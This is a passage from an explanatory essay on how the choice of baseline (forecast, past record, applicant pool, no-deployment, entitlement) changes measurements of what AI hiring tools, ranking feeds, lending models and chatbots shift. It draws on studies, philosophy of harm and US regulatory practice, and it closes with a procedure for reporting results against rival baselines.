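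Suppose a federal agency wants to buy the invented screen, now built on a language model, and its developer has adjusted it for customers in Illinois so that 48 women pass instead of 45. The law firm Baker Botts warned of this kind of conflict in GSA's March draft, under which officials might treat the demographic bias testing that state laws increasingly require as prohibited ideological content. The final clause makes that less likely but still possible. OMB's memo also lets an agency ask whether the developer modified the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one. The developer would have to disclose the adjustment, and the agency would then have to decide whether the screen was biased before the change or after.

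## Measuring what a system shifted after deployment

Even when a contract or statute specifies a baseline, measuring how far a system has shifted outcomes from it is a separate task. The hiring company can look up last year's hires, but it has no record of the hires it would have made this year without the tool. Somebody has to estimate them, and each method of estimation assumes its own baseline.

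### Before and after, holdouts and staggered rollouts

The cheapest method compares the period before a system arrived with the period after. A randomised holdout withholds the system from randomly selected cases, for example by having recruiters fill some vacancies without the tool. In a staggered rollout, some branches of a company get the tool one year and others the next, and the later branches serve as the comparison until they get it.

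| Design | What the company compares | Baseline it builds in | Estimated shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | This year's 27% with last year's 20% | Starting state | +7 points |
| Randomised holdout | 27% with the tool and 24% in the holdout | Inaction, for the held-out vacancies | +3 points |
| Staggered rollout | A rise from 20% to 27% in early branches and from 20% to 24% in late ones | Inaction, if all branches would have changed alike | +3 points |

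The last two designs remove the four points that would have come anyway, but only if the tool doesn't affect the comparison group. Suppose that some women who would have applied to a late branch apply to an early one instead. If the share in the late branches falls to 23% as a result, the staggered design gives an estimate of +4 points. But if the two sets of branches are the same size, women make up 25% of hires across the company, one point above the forecast.

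The company also hires too few people to measure the shift precisely. With 100 hires on each side of the comparison, the difference has a standard error of about six points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point shift at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 3,300 hires on each side.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Even a perfect record of outcomes can mislead if the system helped produce them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Their example is a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

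Suppose that the number of defaults per 100 borrowers is

10 + 0.5 × the predicted number,

so that 10 would default if the bank charged nothing extra for risk. From its old records the bank predicts 10 defaults and sets its rates to match, and 15 borrowers default. It retrains the model on the new records and predicts 15, which leads to 17.5 defaults on average, then 18.75. The distance from 20 halves each time. At 20 the process stops, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. The model now looks perfectly accurate, and defaults have doubled.

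Only a comparison with the original figure shows the total shift, as with the hiring tool that a company replaces every year. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the test compares outcomes with predictions, and by then the two agree. Comparing each year with the one before would not reveal it either, because the yearly shifts shrink from 5 to 2.5 to 1.25.

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's settings and *D*(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when people act on that model. If ℓ(*z*; θ) is the model's loss, or penalty for error, on case *z*, then its performative risk is

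PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(*Z*; θ) over cases *Z* from *D*(θ).

A model is performatively stable if, on the data its own deployment produces, no other model would do better, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. These can be different models, which matters for distributions.

This example uses two groups of equal size, with figures chosen to fit an example in the paper. If the model predicts 50% for everybody, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second have the outcome. When the model moves its prediction for a group away from 50%, the group's true rate moves a fifth as far in the same direction. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, which match the true rates. The optimal model predicts 83% and 17%, while the true rates are 77% and 23%. Its predictions are too extreme, but its average squared error is still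 lower because outcomes are easier to predict when their rates are closer to 0% or 100%. The gap between the groups' true rates is 40 points when everybody gets the same prediction, 50 under the stable model and 53 under the optimal one. A developer who cared only about long-run accuracy would therefore have a reason to widen the gap.

Retraining does not always converge. The bank's predictions converge because each extra predicted default causes only half a real one. If each caused more than one, the predictions would keep climbing. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the loss function is suitably curved and a small change to the model has a limited effect on the data. They also assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times. That assumption may fail if people remember, learn or form habits.

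### Loans that help or harm the borrower

A fairness rule also changes the population. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models how lending changes borrowers' credit scores. A borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan lends only if that chance is above 80%.

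Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. A lending policy does active harm to a group if it lowers the group's average score, and relative harm if the average is lower than it would have been under a bank that simply maximised profit. In the terms used for agents, the baseline for active harm is inaction, since they assume that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged on average. Relative harm takes the bank's ordinary conduct as its baseline.

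The two can diverge. For example, in a hypothetical group of 100 loan applicants, 30 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 40 have a 40% chance. The bank lends to the safest applicants first.

| Loans to the group | Average change in score | Compared with the profit-maximising bank |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (maximum profit) | +15.75 | 0 |
| 60 | +18 | +2.25 |
| 80 | +6 | −9.75 |
| 100 | −6 | −21.75 |

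A rule that raises lending from 30 loans to 60 helps the group under both baselines, since the group is better off than with no loans and better off than without the rule. At 80 loans, the group is better off than with no loans but worse off than without the rule. At 100, it is worse off than with no loans.

Liu and colleagues then simulated the policies on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Requiring equal lending rates for black and white applicants lowered the black group's average score when a default cost the bank four times the profit on a good loan, but not when it cost ten times that profit. Equalising lending rates only among people who would repay did not lower the group's average score in either setting, and neither did maximising profit.

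These are simulations of a single round of lending with assumed gains and losses, so they don't show that any real rule hurt anyone. The result also depends on accurate scores. If the bank underestimates how reliably the disadvantaged group repays, lending more to that group is less likely to harm it. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) points out that Liu and colleagues assume the link between a decision and its later effect is known. Its method replaces the assumed formula with records of applicants' finances, which the bank must collect after an existing model has made decisions. That seems a more realistic requirement for a rule, though it means waiting for the effects to appear.

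### Police patrols that create their own evidence

A bank at least learns whether its borrowers repay, but police software may get data only from the places where it sends officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls, in which each colour stands for a neighbourhood. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of that colour.

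Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in one neighbourhood and an 11% chance in the other. Ensign and colleagues' goal is to allocate patrols in proportion to crime, which would give the neighbourhoods about 48% and 52% of them. In the urn model, however, practically every patrol eventually goes to the second neighbourhood. If the two crime rates are equal, the long-run split is random, with odds that depend on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. The old arrest record therefore continues to act as a baseline, however much new data is collected.

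Including crimes reported by residents weakens the feedback loop. With equal weight on reported and discovered crimes, the paper's formula gives the first neighbourhood about 46% of patrols, close to the correct 48%. This error is far smaller than sending no patrols there, but the result assumes that residents in both neighbourhoods report crime at the true rate. In a simulation based on two districts of Oakland, California, the busier district should have received 56.7% of patrols but received 100% when the urn model was updated only with discovered crimes.

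The proposed repair is to discard some of the data. If police spend 90% of their days in one district and 10% in another, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes they discover in the first and 10% of those in the second. Districts with equal crime rates then produce equal records. When Ensign and colleagues filtered the inputs to PredPol, a commercial prediction program, this way, its predictions fluctuated around the correct ratio instead of drifting away from it. The repair cancels the software's own influence on the data, but it cannot correct a record skewed for other reasons, such as officers overlooking certain offences in certain streets.

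### The chronological feed as a control

Social media offer the best-studied example of a holdout. When Twitter began ranking posts by predicted relevance in 2016, it left a random 1% of its users with the old feed, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They defined amplification as

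(share of ranked-feed users who saw a set of posts ÷ share of chronological-feed users who saw it) − 1.

"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" tracked posts from 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Compared with a chronological feed, Twitter's ranking amplified every major party, but in six of the countries it amplified the main party of the right more than the main party of the left. In the seventh, Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. Amplification in Canada was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in the United Kingdom it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Labour therefore had more reach than it would have had under a chronological feed, but its reach fell relative to that of the Conservatives.

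Huszár and colleagues found no significant link between party and amplification when they looked at politicians individually. This is compatible with their party-level result because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and each politician reaches 10 people in the chronological group and 20 in an equally large ranked group. In the chronological group, both politicians in each party reach the same 10 people. In the ranked group, one party's politicians reach the same 20 people, while the other's reach 20 different people each, or 40 in total. Each politician's amplification is 100%, but the parties' figures are 100% and 300%. A rule against political amplification has to specify whether it limits the figure for individual politicians or for parties.

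The chronological feed is a good baseline for finding out what ranking changed, but nobody has shown that it is neutral in the sense of distributing attention fairly. It treats posts alike, so an account that posts twenty times a day gets twenty times the space of one that posts once. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) found that news outlets were much more dominant in Twitter's chronological timeline than in the ranked one, and that the chronological timeline was open to spam from frequent posters.

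The holdout was also not fully isolated, because its members saw posts that users of the ranked feed had found and shared. This probably made the two groups more alike and the estimates too low. Twitter had also used earlier differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment had changed the ranking whose effects it was measuring.

### Turning the ranking off, and turning it on

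Changing what people see is easier than changing what they think. Before the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, one hypothesis was that this would reduce polarisation over issues. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) found in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that the switch substantially changed the content people saw but did not significantly change polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes over three months.

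Here the ranked feed was the control and the chronological feed the treatment, the reverse of Twitter's arrangement, so Meta's decisions could change the baseline. During the study, the company made 63 emergency changes to the normal Facebook feed, which reduced the misinformation in it. The chronological feed was therefore compared with a ranked feed that had less misinformation than usual, and the result is weak evidence of how the two feeds would differ in an ordinary month.

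Another study in the series, *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024), reports that deactivating people's accounts before the vote reduced their political participation, mainly online. Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on an overall index of knowledge, although people knew less about general news.

A later experiment on X (formerly Twitter) suggests why switching off a ranking system may reveal so little about its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter of the 4,965 who finished had already been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the ranking on as well as off.

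| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Index of views on policy and current events | 0.12 standard deviations to the right | No significant change |
| Calling the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 25.2%, against 19.6% without the switch | No significant change |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | No significant change | No significant change |

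The ranked feed also led people to follow more conservative activists, and those who later left the ranked feed kept following them. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so the algorithm still affects a feed that is supposed to be free of its influence. Among people who began with a chronological feed, seven weeks of ranking raised conservative accounts' share of posts in their chronological feeds by nine percentage points.

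The two switches measure different effects, much as the inaction and stepwise baselines do for an agent. Switching the ranking on comes closer to measuring its effect on someone it has not yet influenced. Switching it off measures only what seven more weeks of ranking add to its past effects, and that addition can be zero even if the total effect is large. Perdomo and colleagues' model leaves out this kind of memory, in which past effects persist.

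These results call for some caution because people who choose a chronological feed may react differently from those who don't. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but could not rule out differences in personality. The shift to the right also depends on the baseline. Conservative posts made up about 31% of the political posts in chronological feeds and 34% in ranked ones. The ranking therefore favoured conservatives relative to the chronological feed, but it also brought the feed slightly closer to an even split between the two sides.

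In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, then changed where those posts appeared in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. This changed how participants felt about the other party. The null results from Meta and X therefore apply to particular feeds over particular weeks, and don't prove that ranking can't affect polarisation.

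### Chatbots that persuade and texts that converge

Chatbots are easier to test because a researcher can randomise a single conversation. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Equal treatment would therefore not have had a neutral effect, because if equal numbers from each camp had talked to the opposing model, their average opinion would have moved about 1.2 points towards Harris.

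The size of such effects depends on how developers train and instruct the model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Extra training raised a model's persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changes to its instructions raised it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

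AI writing help can change the distribution of what people write without pushing writers in a chosen direction. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some of their 293 writers story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another. This change would be a gain under a rule that protected average quality but a loss under one that protected variety.

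The effect depends on the model. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He asked people to write essays alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Essays became significantly less diverse with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3. Both this study and Doshi and Hauser's used unaided writing as the baseline, which was easy to obtain when few people habitually asked a chatbot first.

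### Who gains when training pools preferences

Training on human feedback is a plausible source of convergence because it combines many people's preferences into one model. Developers show annotators pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and usually train on all the choices together. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) works out how this affects each annotator.

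Their baseline is a coin flip between the two answers. If a person values one answer *u* points more than the other and the model picks it with probability *q*, that person's welfare is the average over all questions of

*u* · (*q* − ½).

Suppose that 70 of 100 people prefer detailed answers and 30 prefer short ones, each by one point. Compared with a model that picks between the two by coin flip, a model that always gives detailed answers is worth +0.5 to each of the 70 and −0.5 to each of the 30, for a total of 20. Training on everyone's pooled choices would instead produce a model that gives detailed answers 70% of the time, which is worth +0.2 to each person in the majority and −0.2 to each person in the minority, for a total of 8. If nobody may do worse than under the coin flip, the model has to flip the coin, and the total is zero. With many questions there is more room for compromise,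 since people who lose on one can win on another.

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators who had compared chatbot answers. Some annotators did worse under pooled training than under a coin flip, and some also did worse under a model built to maximise total welfare. Setting a limit on individual harm removed those losses but lowered average welfare, and a small number of people with unusual preferences accounted for most of that decrease.

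This establishes that some people lose from pooling. The paper plots how the participation of different demographic groups affects other people, but it does not identify any group that loses. Its figures are also calculated from fitted preferences, which assume that how much a person likes an answer is a weighted sum of 15 features. They do not measure what happened to anyone after a model was deployed. A person who loses compared with a coin flip may still be better off than with no chatbot, and a user deciding whether to subscribe would care about the second comparison.

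### When nobody is left untouched

Experiments with a control group need people the system has not reached. Once nearly everyone uses chatbots, even those who don't will read text that chatbots helped write, talk to people chatbots have persuaded, and apply for jobs that software has sorted. This violates the stable unit treatment value assumption, which requires that one person's treatment not affect another's outcome.

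A simple model shows how much a holdout can miss. Let a person's writing have a similarity score, measuring how closely it resembles everyone else's, of

50 + 2*u* + 6*s*,

where *u* is 1 for someone who uses a chatbot and 0 for someone who doesn't, and *s* is the share of people who use one. The 6 reflects style that people pick up from their reading. If nobody used chatbots the score would be 50, and if everybody did it would be 58, so the full effect is 8 points. Now let a company hold back a random 1% of people. Users score 57.94 and the holdout scores 55.94. The experiment reports an effect of 2 points, a quarter of the true figure, and a larger sample would only make the wrong answer more precise.

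The obvious substitutes for an unexposed comparison group also have faults. People who refuse to use chatbots are atypical, and they read the same websites as everyone else. Texts from before chatbots existed are free of their influence, but comparing them with today's texts also picks up every other change in how people write. Researchers can randomise whole schools or towns instead of individuals, so that the people around a non-user are non-users too. This works fairly well for effects that spread through classrooms or local conversation, but badly for those that spread over the internet.

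A staggered launch gives the best chance of a usable comparison, especially across countries with separate languages and media. The company has to plan it in advance and start collecting records in the later countries before it launches there. After the last launch, researchers can still measure what happens when one person stops using the system, but they can no longer observe a society without it.

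## Defending a baseline and reporting the result under its rivals

A well-planned launch might show that the hiring tool raised women's share of hires three points above the forecast, but it would not show that the forecast is the right baseline. A woman the company rejected may care more about how the result compares with women's share of applicants, and a man who lost out may care more about how it compares with their share of last year's hires. The company needs to justify its choice of baseline with reasons it can give to both.

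### The case for leaving things as they were

People make plans around the existing distribution. Someone who trained for a trade expected a certain chance of a job in it, and planning becomes harder if software can change that chance without notice. The vendor of a scoring program also lacks a legislature's authority to redistribute jobs, because voters elect legislators and can remove them if they dislike the result.

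A third argument draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), which argued that an economy depends on knowledge of particular circumstances that is scattered among many people and that no planner could collect. Recruiters may likewise have learned things about a job that nobody wrote down. But the argument depends on how good their feedback was. Recruiters find out when they have hired badly, but they seldom find out how well the people they rejected would have done, so a mistaken belief about women could last for decades.

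The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a useful check, the reversal test, in 2006. If a manager thinks 27% women is too many and 13% is too few, Bostrom and Ord would ask why last year's 20% is about right. The manager may have a reason, such as the expense or disruption of any change. If not, the manager probably prefers 20% just because it is familiar.

### Sunstein on Lochner, and his critics

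In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the United States Supreme Court struck down a law that barred bakery employees from working more than ten hours a day or sixty hours a week. Five of the nine justices thought the law violated freedom of contract. Almost all American lawyers came to regard the decision as wrong, but Colby and Smith (2015) note in *The Return of Lochner* that these lawyers disagree about why. Many conservatives object that the Constitution does not mention freedom of contract, while liberals typically object that this freedom does not deserve constitutional protection.

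The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a different explanation in "Lochner's Legacy" (1987). He argued that the justices had treated the market under the common law (judge-made rules of property and contract) as part of nature, so respecting what people already had seemed neutral and redistributing it seemed partisan. But the state makes and enforces the rules of property, so the resulting distribution is partly its work, and the choice to treat that distribution as natural needs a reason.

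Two minimum-wage cases show the Court changing its baseline. In 1923 it described a minimum wage as forcing employers to support poor workers. In 1937 it upheld one and described low pay as a subsidy from the community to the employer. Suppose a worker needs $12 an hour to live on and the market pays $9. A $12 minimum takes $3 an hour from the employer if the baseline is the market wage, but having no minimum gives the employer $3 an hour if the baseline is a living wage.

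Bernstein (2003), in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, rejects Sunstein's history. He argues that the justices did not think the common law was natural, were not trying to preserve a natural distribution of wealth, and abandoned *Lochner* for reasons other than realising that inaction was the wrong baseline. In his *Reply* (2003), Sunstein concedes that his article was not legal history and calls Bernstein's work extremely valuable, but maintains that the Court's narrow view of what states could regulate was closely connected to its use of common-law baselines. The argument about baselines does not depend on who is right about the history, because property rules are a product of law whatever the justices of 1905 believed.

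It is harder to say what should replace the status quo. Sunstein wanted governments to justify their baselines with public reasons, even when they leave things alone. In *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, a review of Sunstein's 1993 book *The Partial Constitution*, Bennett complains that Sunstein never specifies what counts as a reason. For example, Sunstein favoured extensive regulation of broadcasters but only mild regulation of newspapers. Anyone reasoning from scratch would want to know why the two should be treated differently, and Bennett suspects that Sunstein was deferring to existing practice.

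The book also defends private property because it gives people stability, encourages investment and makes citizens less dependent on the whims of the state. Bennett finds this hard to reconcile with Sunstein's distrust of the status quo. The two positions seem consistent to the extent that stability is itself a reason to keep an arrangement. But Bennett is right that requiring reasons for a baseline does not determine which baseline to choose. He also points out that if officials judge each new regulation separately, the regulations may together create the insecurity that property is meant to prevent, and that if they reconsider the whole system every time, nobody can rely on anything. A company can avoid most of this problem by justifying its baseline once, for a fixed period.

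### Defaults that somebody has to choose

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made a related argument about everyday choices. A cafeteria has to put some food at the front of the line, and people take more of whatever is there. Harvard Magazine's *Cass Sunstein on the constitution in the 21st century* (2014) summarises Sunstein's conclusion that no design is neutral. He would put the apples before the Fritos, since students can still take the Fritos.

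In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein argue that telling a cafeteria to arrange food so that students pick what they would have picked by themselves may mean nothing if the arrangement affects the choice. Suppose that 60% of students take whichever of two snacks comes first. Apples then get 60% when they come first and 40% when they come second, and neither figure shows what students would choose without any influence. Randomizing the order gives apples 50% on average. This treats the two snacks alike, but the order still affects what students eat each day.

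A list of job applicants raises the same difficulty if recruiters read it from the top. Alphabetical order looks neutral but helps applicants whose names come early in the alphabet. The company has to choose some order, and every order has effects, but that does not excuse one designed to push a particular group toward the bottom.

### Harms that would have happened anyway

The main argument for a no-deployment baseline is that it isolates what the system caused. The vendor of the hiring tool did not bring more women into the trade, so it should get neither credit nor blame for that change.

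Philosophers make the same comparison when they define harm. On the counterfactual comparative account, set out formally in Hanna's *Harm* (2015), an event is harmful overall for someone if and only if she would have been better off without it. Counterfactual accounts are still dominant, according to the abstract of Adam Wingårdh's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (LSE, 2026), although Wingårdh argues against them.

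Omissions are a problem for this account. In an example from Klocksiem (2022), Batman does not give Robin a new set of golf clubs. Robin is worse off than if Batman had given him the clubs, but Batman has not harmed him. A no-deployment baseline gives the right answer here, because a system that withholds a gift leaves people where they would have been without the system.

This baseline gives the same answer even when the omission is inexcusable. Suppose the company's old application form rejects any surname with a hyphen, and the tool's vendor notices the fault and could fix it in ten minutes. If the vendor does nothing, the applicants are no worse off than they would have been without the tool, so the measured shift is zero. A rule that uses this baseline therefore needs a separate duty to fix, or at least report, serious faults that are easy to fix.

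The comparison also misses harms that another cause would have produced anyway, which philosophers call cases of preemption. If the tool rejects a well-qualified woman whom the recruiters would also have rejected, she is no worse off than she would have been without it, even though the recruiters never saw her application. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) gives a related example in which someone must choose which of two children will live. One child dies either way, so a simple counterfactual comparison shows no harm to the person choosing. Under the paper's definition, that person is harmed, because the definition is based on what the choice caused and compares that outcome with a default level of well-being.

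*Counterfactual harm* (2022) suggests comparing an action with a chosen default action or policy, which need not be inaction. The default might be a placebo when judging a medicine, and standard clinical practice when judging a negligent doctor. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients would recover with a placebo, 70 with standard treatment and 60 under a negligent doctor. The doctor's work counts as a benefit of 10 extra recoveries if the default is the placebo, but as a harm of 10 lost recoveries if it is standard treatment. For the hiring tool, the default could be a competent recruiter, who would have noticed the fault with hyphens, though someone would have to define "competent".

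Even with a fixed default, a total can hide individual losses. The forecast implied 48 women among the 200 hires, and the company hired 54. The gain of six might mean that 20 women got jobs because of the tool and 14 others missed out because of it. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) treats adding up harm across people as a separate problem from measuring the harm to each person. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an AI's harm relative to a baseline decision so that the harm can never fall below zero. Under such a measure, the 14 losses would count however many other women gained.

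### What people had, would have had and were owed

A historical baseline, which is a rival to the counterfactual one, compares a person's situation with her past. A third, moral baseline compares it with what she was owed. Suppose a patient with a worsening disease rates her health at 10 before treatment and 7 after it. Without treatment it would have fallen to 4, and with the care the hospital owed her it would have been 8. She is 3 points worse off than before, 3 points better off than she would have been without treatment, and 1 point short of what she was owed.

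The historical baseline has had fewer defenders. Rabenberg, in *Harm*, notes that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held a version of it in 1990 and had rejected it by 2011. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, argues that it is more plausible than the counterfactual baseline, and combines it with the idea that being badly off can be a harm without any comparison. *What it means for an event to harm* also defends a historical baseline, as part of an account in which harming someone means causing her to be worse off. These disputes are about the meaning of "harm", so they cannot settle which baseline a hiring rule should use, but they show that the historical baseline is a serious candidate.

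Robert Nozick's article "Coercion" (1969) shows why one might want a moral baseline. In its example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer when compared with an ordinary morning, because it would leave the slave better off, but a threat when compared with what the slave is owed, which is never to be beaten. A no-deployment baseline works badly in such cases because it uses whatever would have happened as the standard, even if that would have been unjust.

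The applicant and population baselines for hiring are moral ones too. They have the advantage that everyone can see the value behind them, but people dispute that value. Isaiah Berlin wrote that dividing a cake equally among ten people needs no justification but dividing it unequally does. Nozick would have objected that a just division depends on who baked the cake.

If 300 qualified women and 700 qualified men apply for 200 jobs, the applicant baseline means hiring 20% of each group. The population baseline means hiring 100 of each, or 33% of the women and 14% of the men. Supporters of the population baseline would have to defend that difference to the men, or persuade the company to widen its pool of applicants first, while supporters of the applicant baseline would have to defend the company's definition of "qualified".

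### The no-action baseline in American regulation

American regulators have long used a no-action baseline. A 1993 executive order requires agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their options, "including the alternative of not regulating". The budget office, OMB, explains how in Circular A-4. The September 2003 version defines the baseline as the agency's best estimate of how the world would look without the proposed rule. This forecast should allow for changes in markets and other regulations. If several baselines are reasonable and the choice among them matters, the circular tells agencies to consider measuring costs and benefits against each.

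OMB replaced this version in November 2023. President Trump ordered its return in January 2025 (govinfo, 2025), and OMB complied in February, according to *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (Dudley, 2025). Dudley, who once ran the OMB office that reviews regulations, had warned that partisan-looking guidance would endanger the acceptance of regulatory analysis itself.

The dispute over the two versions was mostly about choices other than the baseline. The 2003 text places a particularly heavy burden of proof on some kinds of regulation, such as price controls in competitive markets. The 2023 draft said only that their net benefits were particularly hard to demonstrate. A no-action baseline does not by itself create a presumption against regulation, because an agency can measure effects from inaction without favouring it.

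*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the revised circular also recommended distributional weights, which count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. Suppose a rule costs rich people $300 and gives poor people $200. Under the same baseline, the net result is a loss of $100 if all dollars count equally, but a gain of $100 if each dollar to a poor person counts double.

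### A procedure for reporting

The philosopher Alastair Norcross would probably doubt that any one baseline deserves priority. On his view, an act leaves someone worse off than one alternative would have and better off than another, and whether people call it harmful depends on the context. *Some Acts Really Harm* replies that moral theorists can still classify some acts as harmful without naming an alternative each time.

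A report can follow Norcross and list several comparisons, but a rule with penalties needs one that decides. The following procedure allows for both:

1. Name the baseline, its source and date, and the person or body that chose it. Do this before the results come in.
2. State the question that the baseline answers.
3. Compute the shift under the rivals that affected people would put forward, including at least one from the past, one without the system and one based on entitlement.
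4. Report where the sign changes.
5. Set a tolerance and a review date, and state what happens if the system exceeds the tolerance.

Grimmelmann and colleagues recommend restricting a system to a narrower application, and doing so may leave fewer rival baselines. The tolerance reflects Raz's point that neutrality comes in degrees.

One objection is that a company could bury an awkward result among flattering ones. Naming the deciding baseline in advance limits this, because the company cannot choose a different one after seeing the figures. Another objection is that whoever chooses the baseline may have a stake in the result. If the managers who bought the hiring tool also write the forecast, they can make the tool look better for women by predicting 21% instead of 24%. Somebody else should therefore write the forecast, or at least approve it, before the company starts using the tool.

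### The hiring tool's report

Suppose the company wants to know what the tool did, so it chooses the personnel department's forecast as the deciding baseline, with a tolerance of five points. Its report would include the following table. The ranges are 95% intervals that allow for chance in 200 hires a year, but not for errors in the forecast or the other reference figures.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Shift in points | Range | Within 5 points? |
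|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's hires, 20% | Has women's share changed? | +7 | −1 to +15 | No |
| Forecast without the tool, 24% | What did the tool change? | +3 | −3 to +9 | Yes |
| Qualified applicants, 30% | Did women get jobs in proportion to the pool? | −3 | −9 to +3 | Yes |
| Working-age population, 50% | Do hires resemble the public? | −23 | −29 to −17 | No |

The tool passes because the forecast is the deciding baseline. The result changes sign at a baseline of 27%, which lies between the forecast and the applicant pool, and only the gap from the population baseline is clearly larger than chance would produce. The company should report this and should not claim that the tool helped women.

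The position of the sign change also shows which disputes matter. If a stricter definition of "qualified" lowered women's share of the pool from 30% to 28%, the company would still be hiring too few women by that baseline, but at 26% the shortfall would become a surplus of one point. The company should therefore publish its definition of "qualified". No plausible argument about the population figure would change the sign of the last row.

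The company should check the tolerance against the number of hires. If the tool had no effect and the forecast was right, the company would still miss by more than five points in about one year out of twelve. Over three years and 600 hires, it could cut the tolerance to three points with about the same risk of a false alarm. A sensible plan is to check the five-point limit every year and the three-point limit after the third. After a breach, the company should investigate before it changes the tool, because the forecast may have been wrong.

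The review date matters because the forecast will become outdated. If the expected share without the tool rises to 26% next year, a comparison with 24% would be off by two percentage points. The company should update the forecast each year but keep the earlier ones in its report, so that readers can see whether the standard has drifted.

The company must still answer a woman who asks why her chance of a job was lower than a man's. It can't answer her with the forecast, because the forecast includes whatever held women back before the tool arrived. The applicant row shows the gap she is asking about, and if that gap persists over several years, the company will have to explain it even though its tool passed.

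### Signs of a hidden baseline

Many claims about AI systems depend on a baseline that nobody has named. Some kinds of wording are worth checking:

- "Unbiased", "neutral" or "balanced" without a comparison. A vendor who calls the hiring tool unbiased could mean that it matches the applicant pool, or only that it copies past decisions accurately.
- Words such as "distort" and "restore", which, like "manipulate" in the executive order, imply a correct original. The speaker should be able to say what it was.
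- "Raw" or "unfiltered" for a model's output before a particular adjustment. People also chose the training data.
- A percentage without a date or a denominator. "Women's share is up 35%" is true of the hiring tool compared with last year, when the forecast without the tool would already have raised it by 20%.
- Inaction described as the absence of a decision. Voting against nearly every Swiss proposal, as two models did, favours existing law.
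- A baseline that changes between reports. If women's share fell from 27% to 26% in the tool's second year and the new forecast was 25%, the company could report a fall of one point or a gain of one point. Readers who saw only the second figure would not know that fewer women had been hired.
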